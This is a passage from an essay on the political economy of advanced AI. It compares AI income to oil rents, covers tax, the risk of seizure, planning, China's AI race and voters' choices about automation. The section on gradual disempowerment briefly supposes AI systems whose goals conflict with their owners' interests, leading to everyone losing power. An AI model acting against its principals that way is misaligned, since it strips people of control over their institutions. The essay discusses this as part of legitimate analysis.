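*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about states, but argues that they can neglect the public without anyone deciding to. It argues that elections are only the most visible way people influence a state. The state also needs people to do its work, and that may restrain it more than elections do.

They describe three ways a government depends on people. It taxes their work, so it gains by making them productive. It needs soldiers and police, who have families among the public and can refuse to fire on a crowd. It also needs officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could take over all of this work, and each replacement would have an ordinary justification. Software is cheaper than clerks and does not take bribes, and a government that keeps human soldiers may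 fall behind a rival that automates. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones.

Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, fewer people will train for it, and the shortage will make AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that competition between countries, rather than moral enlightenment, produced democracy, because countries that educated and empowered their people had better armies and economies. History only partly supports this, since Treisman found that rulers seldom shared power on purpose. Democracy may therefore depend less on rulers' need for workers than Duvenaud thinks. But people would still find democracy harder to defend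 if they could neither strike nor refuse military service.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens, but expects power to end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He points out that machines have human owners, and that if AI systems somehow earned their own money, people could tax it. He thinks it much less likely that everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose power, unless the AI systems had goals that conflicted with their owners' interests.

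Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. If people live on redistributed AI profits, they depend on the state to keep paying, while the state no longer depends on them. Property has a similar weakness, because it keeps its value only if the state is willing to protect it. People who live entirely on dividends cannot recover lost savings by earning a wage, as workers can.

People at the top might also keep their titles but lose their power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, although he has no say in how the government spends it. But this example supports the theory less than it seems to, because English kings noticed what was happening and fought it, losing much of their power through civil war and revolution.

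The two accounts differ on whether the people at the top would also lose control, but this matters little to ordinary citizens, because in both the state has no economic reason to look after them. In a forum discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether losing relative power is necessarily bad. The aristocracy lost influence as industry grew, and few people regret it. But the industrial economy still had a use for human beings, including the aristocrats.

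### Who would get the money?

AI and oil differ in almost every way that affects who ends up with the income.

| | Oil in a typical petrostate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the income arises | At the well | Wherever customers use it |
| Who owns the source | Usually the state | Mostly private companies in a few countries |
| How the state collects | From one company or a few | By taxing profits, sales or payments abroad |
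| What can move | Not the oilfield | Profits and new data centres |
| How many compete to supply it | A limited number of countries with oil | A few companies, or many if AI is cheap to copy |
| What comes from abroad | Equipment and engineers | Chips, AI models and engineers |

The ruler with the data centres in the earlier example collected a share of what foreign companies paid to use them, but such a share is hard to collect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models countries that use AI from abroad. In its model, moving the servers into the country barely changes the long-run outcome. Ordinary corporate tax raises little, because hardly any of the profit appears in the country. A levy on AI sales or a tax on the licence fees that local businesses send abroad would raise more, because the customers are in the country and pay from there, wherever the AI company has its headquarters.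 But even these taxes would shrink the income they fall on.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains how AI profits could escape tax. An AI company can place its intellectual property with a subsidiary in a tax haven, which then charges the company's other subsidiaries for using it. Those subsidiaries then report little profit in the countries where the customers are. Governments that try to attract the company may also undercut each other's tax rates.

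Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits in many oil-producing countries, and oil had no clear effect on democracy. A country that relies on foreign AI might likewise avoid the political resource curse, because its rulers would have no windfall to spend. Avoiding the curse would be of little benefit, though, if the country's workers had also stopped earning taxable wages.

Even a country with its own AI industry may not get an oil-style windfall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the European Union, finds that automation increases tax receipts, but by less than it increases output. This is partly because governments there tax labour more heavily than capital. In an invented example, workers earn 60 of a national income of 100 and pay 40 per cent in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 20 per cent. The government collects 32. AI then raises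 national income to 150, of which workers earn 45 and owners 105. At the same tax rates, the government collects 39. National income has grown by 50 per cent, but tax receipts by only 22 per cent. If the public expects services to grow with the economy, the government will be short of money.

How much governments could collect by raising taxes on capital would depend partly on competition. A government can take most of the rent from oil that is cheap to extract without stopping production. But if a dozen companies offered equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity. Most of the benefit would go to customers, leaving little rent to tax.

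According to Carvalho, if the best AI continues to need enormous investment and secret know-how, a few companies could charge other businesses much of what those businesses gain from using it. They would lose that pricing power if anyone could run powerful AI cheaply, which Carvalho thought had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Even if that happened, large companies that sell AI applications might capture much of the profit, as Google and Amazon did on the internet.

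Tsui found that oil did less harm to democracy where it was expensive to extract, and so less profitable. This suggests that competition between AI companies, which would also lower profits, should make AI less like oil politically. But competition would not make accountants, or other workers who lose work to AI, any more useful.

Oil gave governments an independent income without making people's skills worthless. A Venezuelan engineer whose government no longer wanted them could still find work in another country. If AI did all the work everywhere, it would be harder for people to escape a bad government, because no other country would need their labour either. In this respect, AI could leave people weaker than oil does even if it produced no rents.

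### Oil is found, but AI has to be built

An oilfield exists whatever kind of government rules the land above it, but somebody has to decide to build a data centre. *Compute Curse* (2026), a blog post that likens the growth of computing power to a resource boom, raises this difference as an objection to its own comparison. Builders also have to wait a long time for a return. The largest data centres typically take several years to build, according to *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion site, which is to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four or five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two.

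An AI system also goes out of date. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its owner could never passively collect rents like an oil sheikh, because competitors would always be building something better or cheaper. The owner would have to keep spending to maintain the income.

This gives a ruler a reason to keep promises to investors. Suppose a country's data centres earn $10 billion a year after costs, and the ruler can either tax this income at 40 per cent or seize the data centres. If he taxes it, the owners keep replacing old equipment and he gets $4 billion every year. If he seizes the data centres, no one will invest again, and the income will fall by 30 per cent a year as the chips age. Suppose also that he values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today. The tax is then worth $44 billion to him, and the seizure only about $28 billion.

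He would, however, seize an oilfield if its income fell by only 5 per cent a year afterwards, because the seizure would be worth about $73 billion. With these numbers, seizure is profitable whenever the income falls by less than 15 per cent a year. The need to renew AI can therefore give its owners a protection that the oil companies lacked in the 1970s.

But a ruler can keep promises to a few large investors while denying rights to everyone else, just as the judges of Barbados protected its planters. A state that built its own data centres would not need to reassure private investors, although it would still have to find the money and the engineers. China has become one of the two leading AI powers without competitive elections. The cost of building AI gives rulers a reason to provide reliable electricity, enforce contracts and treat a limited number of specialists well. It gives them much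 less reason to educate everyone or let them vote.

### What if AI replaces the experts too?

Oil states have always needed expertise, and most have bought much of it abroad. Venezuela's oil industry suffered badly after Hugo Chávez fired its striking staff. A ruler whose income comes from AI also needs chips and engineers, and most countries will have to get at least some from abroad.

Foreign suppliers can use this need as leverage. Carvalho warns that if a few American companies supplied much of the world's AI, they could withdraw it from another country, with much the same effect as a national strike. A ruler who replaced workers with foreign AI would therefore be less vulnerable to strikes at home but could be threatened with a cutoff from abroad. The foreign company or its government might demand better treatment of the country's citizens, but would more likely demand lower taxes or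 military cooperation.

AI could eventually remove this dependence as well. If it could design chips, run the factories that make them, and repair and guard the power stations, a ruler would need neither foreign experts nor skilled citizens. No oil state has been that independent. Even Saudi Arabia relied on hiring more people for its interior ministry during the 2011 uprisings, and people in such jobs can change sides. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines under a ruler's control would not refuse orders or build a following.

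Income from AI, unlike income from oil, also would not run out. Saudi Arabia has tried to develop other industries partly because demand for oil will eventually fall, and it has opened more jobs to women in the process. Drago and Laine argue that a state living on AI would have far less reason to diversify, since AI keeps improving. If its AI industry could maintain and renew itself, the ruler would no longer have a reason to keep promises to outside investors.

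That would require far more than good software. An AI system may design a better chip in an afternoon, but someone still has to build or refit a factory to produce it. Drago and Laine themselves expect robots to arrive more slowly than AI that can do office work. For a time, a ruler might be able to do without most office workers but still need foreign chips, private investment and human technicians. During that time, the cost of building AI would give an advantage to at least some good institutions. If AI and robots later did the building work too, that advantage would fade, first in the few countries large enough to make everything at home, while smaller states would probably still depend on foreigners.

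### Which lessons from oil apply?

Oil has not generally made countries poorer, so its history gives little reason to fear that AI will. Oil's political lessons are more useful, but whether they apply to AI depends on who owns the AI and who controls the tax revenue.

A country would most closely resemble a modern oil state if its government owned the AI industry or took most of its profits, and voters had little say over the money. An autocrat in such a country could probably stay in power longer, as oil-rich autocrats seem to have done since about 1980. Oil windfalls have rarely changed the politics of established democracies, but those democracies still needed workers and soldiers, so their record is less reassuring about a future in which democracies need neither.

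If private companies owned the AI and the government depended on taxing them, it would have to listen to them. Kuwait's rulers listened to merchants while they depended on the merchants' money, and stopped when oil revenue replaced it. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax to strike a deal with the AI industry, which would pay more tax in return for a say in how the money is spent. The political influence that comes with paying taxes would then go to a few companies.

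*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are already discussing such taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. It overstates the evidence from oil by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But its advice to act early fits what happened in Kuwait, where merchants already had some power when the oil money arrived. Davidson is less worried about timing, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. But they can do so only while they still have the votes or bargaining power to force a response.

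An early tax on AI would also give the government an income that does not depend on its citizens' work, which is how the trouble in oil states began. Norway avoided that trouble because voters already controlled the government when the oil money arrived. For the same reason, a tax on AI is safer where parliament decides how to spend the revenue and can remove the people who misuse it.

Citizens could instead own shares in AI companies and pay tax on the dividends. The government would again depend on millions of taxpayers, and voters would have the same reason for restraint as the majority in Olson's theory. Share ownership would not give anyone a reason to pay for schools, but it would spread economic power more widely than a government payment could. However, shares are easier to take than skills. A government that robs skilled workers still needs them to work the next year, but after confiscating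 shares it needs nothing more from their former owners. Broad ownership can help keep a democracy healthy, but shareholders who could not work would need courts and elections to protect their property.

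## Would open institutions still raise output if AI did the work and the research?

Open institutions would probably still raise output, because investors would still want protection from seizure and new firms would still need freedom to compete. But closed states could partly compensate by building data centres themselves, copying foreign AI and collecting information that people used to keep from them.

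In the model of the ruler's choice, the gain from people's skills faded as the labour share fell, but openness also helped a country use its resources better. The model kept the number of machines fixed, so it left out the extra machines that investors build where they trust the government. If machines did everything, the economic case for open institutions would rest on this extra investment and the better use of resources.

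### Why lenders trusted England after 1688

James I of England spent about £486,000 in 1617 and took in £450,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown's lands after war with Spain. James sold another quarter and his son, Charles I, sold the rest, and each sale reduced revenue in later years. Both kings also borrowed, mostly by threatening lenders. James took a one-year loan of £111,891 in 1604–05 and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

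North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that lenders avoided the English Crown before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because nobody could make the king keep his word. After Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and the courts became independent of the Crown. The Crown could borrow more because it had less power to break its agreements, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

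A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay even without a parliament. North and Weingast think this reason is weakest when he most needs money, because a king who may soon lose his throne has little use for future credit. He also has less reason to repay if he can find other lenders. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

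The same could happen to the owners of data centres. The ruler in the earlier example gained more from taxing them than from seizing them because he was patient and valued a dollar next year at 91 cents today. With the other figures unchanged, he would seize the data centres if he valued next year's dollar at less than 83 cents. If a rebellion made him value it at 50 cents, seizure would be worth about $15 billion to him and the tax only $8 billion. Investors who expect their data centres to last through a crisis therefore need someone who can stop the ruler from seizing them.

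Historians still argue about how much the Glorious Revolution of 1688 changed. Cox (2012) reports that critics have found no sharp break in many economic measures, but he agrees with North and Weingast that the state's access to credit improved. One critic, Gregory Clark, found no sign that the Revolution affected returns on private capital. The evidence for a benefit is therefore stronger for state borrowing than for private investment, which most data centres need.

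### What fear of seizure would cost

Fear of seizure should do more damage as machines take over the work. Suppose that investors want to earn 5 per cent a year and that equipment loses 10 per cent of its value annually. A machine then has to bring in 15 per cent of its price each year. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will seize it, it has to bring in about 20 per cent. Investors will buy fewer machines, and in the standard textbook model output falls to

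(15/20)^(m/(1 − m))

of its former level, where m is the share of national income that goes to the owners of machines. The table shows the loss for three labour shares, and also for equipment that loses 30 per cent of its value a year, as AI chips might.

| Labour share | Output lost, long-lived equipment | Output lost, fast-ageing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 13% | 6% |
| 1/3 | 44% | 23% |
| 1/5 | 68% | 41% |

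Secure property rights would be worth more under AI than they are now. A country that scares off investors keeps its workers but ends up short of machines. That shortage is a moderate problem when people do most of the work, but when machines do most of it, the country loses much of its output. The figures depend on a simple model and an assumed level of risk, but the direction of the effect is clear.

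Democracy is only one way to provide that security. Yean (2025), in *The Globalization Origins of Autocratic Rise*, argues that joining Western-led institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) made autocratic governments' promises more believable after 1990. A ruler can also agree to let foreign arbitrators settle disputes.

An elected parliament does not guarantee secure property either. England's Parliament honoured the government's debts partly because it represented people like the lenders. By Olson's reasoning, voters with no share in the AI would have less reason to limit what they take from its owners.

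### Can a state do without investors?

A state that builds its own data centres does not have to win investors' trust, and China might have the money to do it. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. China is also building power stations quickly, which could help it narrow America's lead, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). A government that controls the largest banks can steer people's savings into such projects even if savers would not have chosen them.

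Most governments have neither the savings nor the engineers for this. Even China relies on private companies for its best AI models, and their founders have reason to worry. Jack Ma, founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after criticising financial regulators in 2020.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) suggest in *AI-tocracy* that an autocrat who keeps needing AI for political control might find it easier to commit to protecting the people who make it. The promise would be believable because breaking it would hurt him. It would cover AI companies but not, say, a newspaper or a maker of medical equipment. A large state with high savings can therefore replace some of the trust that investors need and give a favoured industry some of the rest. Fear of seizure would cost smaller closed states much more.

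### Rulers who feared machines

Protecting existing owners is not enough for growth if they can keep newcomers out. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson recount how William Lee showed Elizabeth I a knitting machine in 1589 and asked for a patent. She refused because she thought the machine would turn her subjects into beggars. In the early nineteenth century, Francis I of Austria restricted new factories in Vienna and opposed railways, fearing that they would bring revolution. The first railway in his empire used horses, and its bends were too sharp and its slopes too steep for steam engines to use it later.

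Acemoglu and Robinson think these rulers, like Mobutu, cared more about keeping power than about growth. Factories and railways brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and enriched people who owed nothing to the court.

A data centre does neither to the same extent. It employs few people, often far from any large city, and a government can easily monitor the few companies that own data centres. Rulers might therefore welcome AI where their predecessors would have blocked a cotton mill. They will probably worry more about how people use it. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep their answers in line with "core socialist values".

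AI also threatens privileges that hold a ruling coalition together. A state bank or a licensed law firm loses its rent if any newcomer with an AI system can do the same job for a tenth of the price. The rulers of a limited access order can most easily protect these rents by licensing AI only to the incumbents. The incumbents would cut their costs, but customers would gain little, and nobody would start the businesses that the incumbents had not thought of. Closed states may therefore allow AI while blocking much of the competition that would make it productive.

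### When a new idea needs permission

Free entry helps even when officials are honest and want growth. Economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed why in 1986 by comparing two ways of judging projects. In one, a project goes ahead only if two judges approve it, as when an inventor needs both a ministry and a state bank to agree. In the other, either judge's approval is enough, as when an inventor can try a second investor after the first refuses.

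Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one earns $3 million while a bad one loses $1 million. Each judge independently approves 70 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that go ahead | 49% | 91% |
| Bad projects that go ahead | 9% | 51% |
| Expected profit from one good and one bad project | $1.38m | $2.22m |
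| The same, if AI makes each judge 95% accurate | $2.71m | $2.90m |

The open system wastes more money on bad ideas, but it earns 61 per cent more because it misses so few good ones. If AI made every judge 95 per cent accurate, the lead would shrink to 7 per cent, because the system that gives people fewer chances gains more from better judgement.

AI may not judge radically new ideas well, because it has little past experience to learn from. It also won't help if officials reject a good project because it would compete with a business owned by the minister's brother. But an open economy could lose some of its advantage if all its investors used the same AI system. An inventor who failed to convince one investor would fail with the others for the same reason, whereas the right-hand column assumes that investors' mistakes are independent.

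The same reasoning applies to research. A country that let one laboratory run a million copies of an AI scientist would have plenty of workers, but they might all dismiss the same promising idea. Several competing laboratories with different systems and owners would be more likely to try it.

### Copying and inventing

Closed states have often grown fast while they were catching up. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Soviet economy grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1928 and 1960, mainly because the state moved peasants into factories and filled the factories with machines. By the 1970s there was little left to gain from this, and growth had nearly stopped. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that extractive institutions can support growth for a time, but not the constant innovation a country needs once it reaches the technological frontier and has nobody left to copy.

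The best evidence for this distinction comes from comparing industries. The economists Philippe Aghion, Alberto Alesina and Francesco Trebbi found that political rights went with faster growth in industries close to the frontier. In industries far behind it, these rights made no difference or went with slower growth. They suggested that political rights help new firms enter, which matters most where firms have to innovate.

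Direct evidence on innovation is less favourable to democracies. Yanyan Gao and colleagues examined patents in 156 countries and found that becoming a democracy had no clear effect on how many patents a country produced, how often others cited them or how original they were. Patents measure innovation poorly, especially when companies keep inventions secret, and such a study could easily miss a moderate effect, as Doucette showed for income. Narita also found that research spending has grown more slowly in democracies since 2000. Autocracies have led in some fields, too, and Beraja and colleagues mention Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany.

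Many of the autocracies that have grown fast since 1990 relied on open countries for their growth. Yean finds that, among countries with similar incomes, those scoring ten points lower on a twenty-point democracy scale grew almost one percentage point a year faster. But the autocracies that did well were mainly "engaged reformers", which adopted market institutions and traded with the West. Autocracies that did neither, such as North Korea, have done badly. Engaged reformers produce more than 90 per cent of autocracies' GDP, and China alone produced 62 per cent in 2020. The links between growth and both democracy and reform are correlations, and the poor countries that reformed may already have had many other advantages.

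Yean thinks autocracies had an advantage in exporting partly because they could hold down wages and keep unions weak. If machines made the goods, low wages would no longer provide that advantage. AI would then weaken one of the economic strengths of autocracies as well as the strengths of open states.

AI's effect on copying is harder to predict. Suppose a follower closes a fixed fraction, c, of the gap between its technology and the frontier each year, while the frontier advances at a rate g. The follower settles at c/(c + g) of the frontier level. If c is 10 per cent and g is 2 per cent, it settles at 83 per cent. If AI research raised g to 10 per cent and copying got no faster, the follower would settle at 50 per cent. If AI also helped the follower close half the gap each year, it would settle at 83 per cent again.

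Copying may well speed up that much. In the past, a country that stole a blueprint still lacked the engineers who would draw the next one. A country that gets hold of an AI system capable of research could start to invent for itself, provided it had enough chips to run the system and someone was willing to try out what it proposed. The Soviet Union's problem at the frontier would become less serious, although free entry would still help to turn inventions into products.

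### Can AI plan an economy?

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. A planner would have to find out who uses tin, how badly they need it and what they could use instead. In a market, the price rises, and everyone who can manage with less buys less without hearing about the mine. A foreman who knows that aluminium would do just as well can switch immediately, without first explaining why to an office in the capital that might not understand or might hear of it too late.

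Planning a national economy also requires a very large calculation. With standard methods, computing time in the worst case grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of products. If counting the same good at different places and delivery dates as separate products made the list a thousand times longer, the plan could take about 30 billion times as long to compute. Better computers and algorithms help with this part of the problem.

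The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in The Atlantic (2018) that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. In the twentieth century, a government that gathered all information in one place could not process it fast enough. AI can, and it tends to work better with more data, so centralising information, which once held dictatorships back, might become a strength. In Harari's example, a government that orders everyone to hand over their DNA and medical records could make faster progress in medicine than a country that protects privacy.

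Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that much of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Nobody knows what a new drug or a café is worth until customers choose whether to spend their own money on it or on something else. A planner's AI could learn from past choices, but it would have fewer to learn from if the plan replaced the market that produced them. The economy would also become harder to plan, because companies with their own AI would change their products and methods faster.

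Planners also depend on people who have reasons to lie. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions starved. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make such mistakes worse, because a system that learns from censored and flattering data will confirm what the ruler already believes.

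More data would not solve this. If 40 per cent of people oppose a policy but three-quarters of them hide their view, the government's data will show 10 per cent opposition. Ten times as much data would make the government more certain of the same wrong number.

AI can measure some things directly, which partly gets around people who lie. Satellites can show whether crops are growing, and electricity meters whether a factory is running. Autocrats can also allow a little openness where it serves them. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that China's leaders gain from letting the press report local unrest, because the reports reveal what local officials would rather hide. A ruler can then learn about a failing city without letting anyone question the national leadership.

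So Harari is probably right about some industries. A state could run a power grid or a railway well with AI, because sensors can supply most of the facts and everyone agrees on the goal. His argument is much weaker when the task is discovering what people want or which new idea will work. His argument also matters less than it seems to for the choice between open and closed politics, because Hayek's argument supports markets, which China has had for decades without open politics. China's critics and journalists could mostly add early warning of the government's own mistakes, and AI is unlikely to provide that if officials control what it learns.

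### How unrest helped China's AI companies

Harari's idea that a state's data can help AI companies has some evidence behind it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, where the government both wants the technology and holds the pictures and videos that companies need to improve it. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020
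- almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies
- the new software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government

Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. This could be because growing cities had both more protests and bigger budgets, so the researchers also looked at unrest linked to the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably not how much software the police want, and found similar results. Weather that usually brings people out to protest also had less effect where the police had already bought more of this AI.

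Within two years of their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. The extra software included products for ordinary commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Before the contracts, they had not been producing new software any faster than other companies.

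A government contract might help a company in many ways, such as by giving it useful connections, so the researchers compared police contracts with contracts from public banks, hospitals and schools in the same places. The police contracts led to more new software, both commercial and governmental. One plausible reason is that companies can reuse what they learn from police data. A contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

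This is good evidence that an autocrat's wish for control can support innovation in advanced technology. In later work, the same four economists found that China has an unusual advantage in exporting this technology, and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it.

But the finding does not show that autocracy is better for innovation than democracy. Police contracts in places without unrest led to about as much commercial software as contracts in places with unrest did, so the motive mattered little. Democracies can also buy advanced technology, and Beraja and colleagues point out that America's military research agency, DARPA, helped create the internet by doing so. They also describe most of the new products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI.

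Facial recognition is also unusual because the police are a natural customer and own much of the best data. Chatbots and AI scientists learn largely from text and from problems whose answers a computer can check, so police records add little. An autocrat's wish for control mostly adds to a chatbot maker's costs.

### How far behind is China?

American companies have the strongest publicly available AI models. On Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier issue).

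China's best models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American model had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

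The lag depends on the date and the test. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model came second on another index, behind Claude Opus 5.5, when it was introduced in October. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. American companies may also have better unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer than Raschka's three months.

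Even so, China is much closer to the United States than its chip supply would suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a roughly sevenfold gap. New capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that pace a sevenfold increase takes about two years. If chips alone determined AI progress, China might be two years behind instead of several months.

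Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that China's remote access to foreign data centres in 2026 is equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. By comparison, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, although the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American site.

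Chinese companies have also learned from American models through "distillation", which means training one AI model on another's answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were using distillation without permission and quickly closing the gap. This looks like the growth by copying that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, but copying cannot fully explain China's progress. Many richer countries have had access to the same American models, and none of the leading models in these comparisons comes from Europe, Japan or India.

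### What the race can tell us about institutions

American export controls make China's institutions look worse than they are. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think the controls will keep it from catching up. The shortage affects both what Chinese companies can invent and what they can sell. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July because it did not have enough computing capacity.

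Access to foreign technology, by contrast, makes China's institutions look better than they are. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, lists three things that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and the answers of American models. In November, the American government and AI companies moved to block all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the decline comes from losing chips and how much from losing American models' answers to copy. The restrictions may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers both stricter enforcement and a deal with China that loosens them.

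The two countries also differ in more than their politics. The United States is richer, attracts researchers from around the world and has allies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Some of these advantages may come from its institutions, but a comparison of two countries cannot show how much the institutions contributed. If democracy alone were enough, other democracies should also be ahead of China.

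China's AI industry is also a poor example of a closed economy. Moonshot, DeepSeek and several other private companies compete fiercely with each other, and Moonshot was only founded in 2023. China's politics are closed, but the country has let newcomers challenge established firms in this industry. The industry's success is therefore better evidence for free entry into business than against it. But it also suggests that a country can have enough free entry to get close to the AI frontier without competitive elections or a free press.

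A lag of a few months has so far made little difference to national income. If the frontier economy grows by 2 per cent a year, a country that does everything three months later is only about 0.5 per cent poorer. If AI research raised growth to 30 per cent a year, a three-month lag would make the country 6 per cent poorer. A nine-month lag would make it about 18 per cent poorer, which is more than the 10 to 15 per cent that democracy seems to have added to income after 25 years. The lag might also grow, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers.

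## Would voters slow automation and give up growth?

Most voters live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that other people's wages help pay for. In an open country, they could vote to hold back automation that competes with workers, and the country might lose its growth advantage as a result. They would probably block some automation, especially where it eliminates jobs without making the country much richer. But people harmed by automation have seldom voted against automation itself, and many voters might accept it if they shared in the gains.

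### How much automation would a household vote for?

In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) asked how much automation a country would choose by vote. In their model, firms that replace workers with machines become more productive, but workers then receive a smaller share of national income. How much automation a household wants depends on how much of its income comes from wages rather than from capital, such as shares.

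A simplified version shows why. Suppose a household receives a fraction w of all the wages in the country and a fraction k of all the income from capital. Its income is

w × s × Y + k × (1 − s) × Y

where Y is national income and s is the labour share. At the level of automation that makes Y as large as possible, slightly more or less automation barely changes Y, but it still changes s. If w is greater than k, the household gains from a higher labour share, so it wants to stop before output reaches its peak. If k is greater than w, it wants to carry on past the peak.

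In Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, competing firms would choose the amount of automation that maximises output. In a democracy, the median voter decides, because half of the other voters want more automation and half want less. Wealth is more concentrated than wages, so the median voter relies mainly on wages and chooses less automation than would maximise output. If votes were proportional to wealth, voters might choose more than that amount. Both tendencies strengthen as wealth becomes more concentrated.

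The invented numbers below illustrate this with two households. One earns 90 per cent of the wages and 10 per cent of the capital income, and the other earns the rest.

| Automation | Wages | Capital income | Total output | Worker household | Owner household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Medium | 55 | 55 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| High | 40 | 65 | 105 | 42.5 | 62.5 |

Medium automation produces the most, but the worker household does best with low automation and the owner household with high automation. High automation lowers output because it puts machines into jobs that people did more cheaply, but the owner still gains because wages fall. If most voters resemble the worker household, the country will choose low automation and be 9 per cent poorer than it could be.

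Both households would be better off than with low automation if they agreed to medium automation and the owner paid the worker 5. The worker would then have 60 and the owner 50.

Roy and Saha (2025), in *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace*, modelled elections in which parties can promise both to limit automation and to share its gains. When AI is very productive, the parties allow as much automation as possible and distribute all the gains among workers, most of whom can expect to end up better off. When the gains are small, the parties limit automation to protect skilled workers, including the median voter. Less skilled workers can still lose their jobs, and they get no compensation.

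If this is right, voters will mostly give up small gains and accept large ones. But the deal requires a government that can collect the gains, which is difficult if profits go to AI companies abroad. The deal may also fail in poorer countries. In *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy*, Roy and Saha considered workers who lose modern jobs and move into a less productive traditional sector, where they push down wages. If that sector is large, its workers also have reason to oppose automation, and voters reject it completely.

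### Resistance so far

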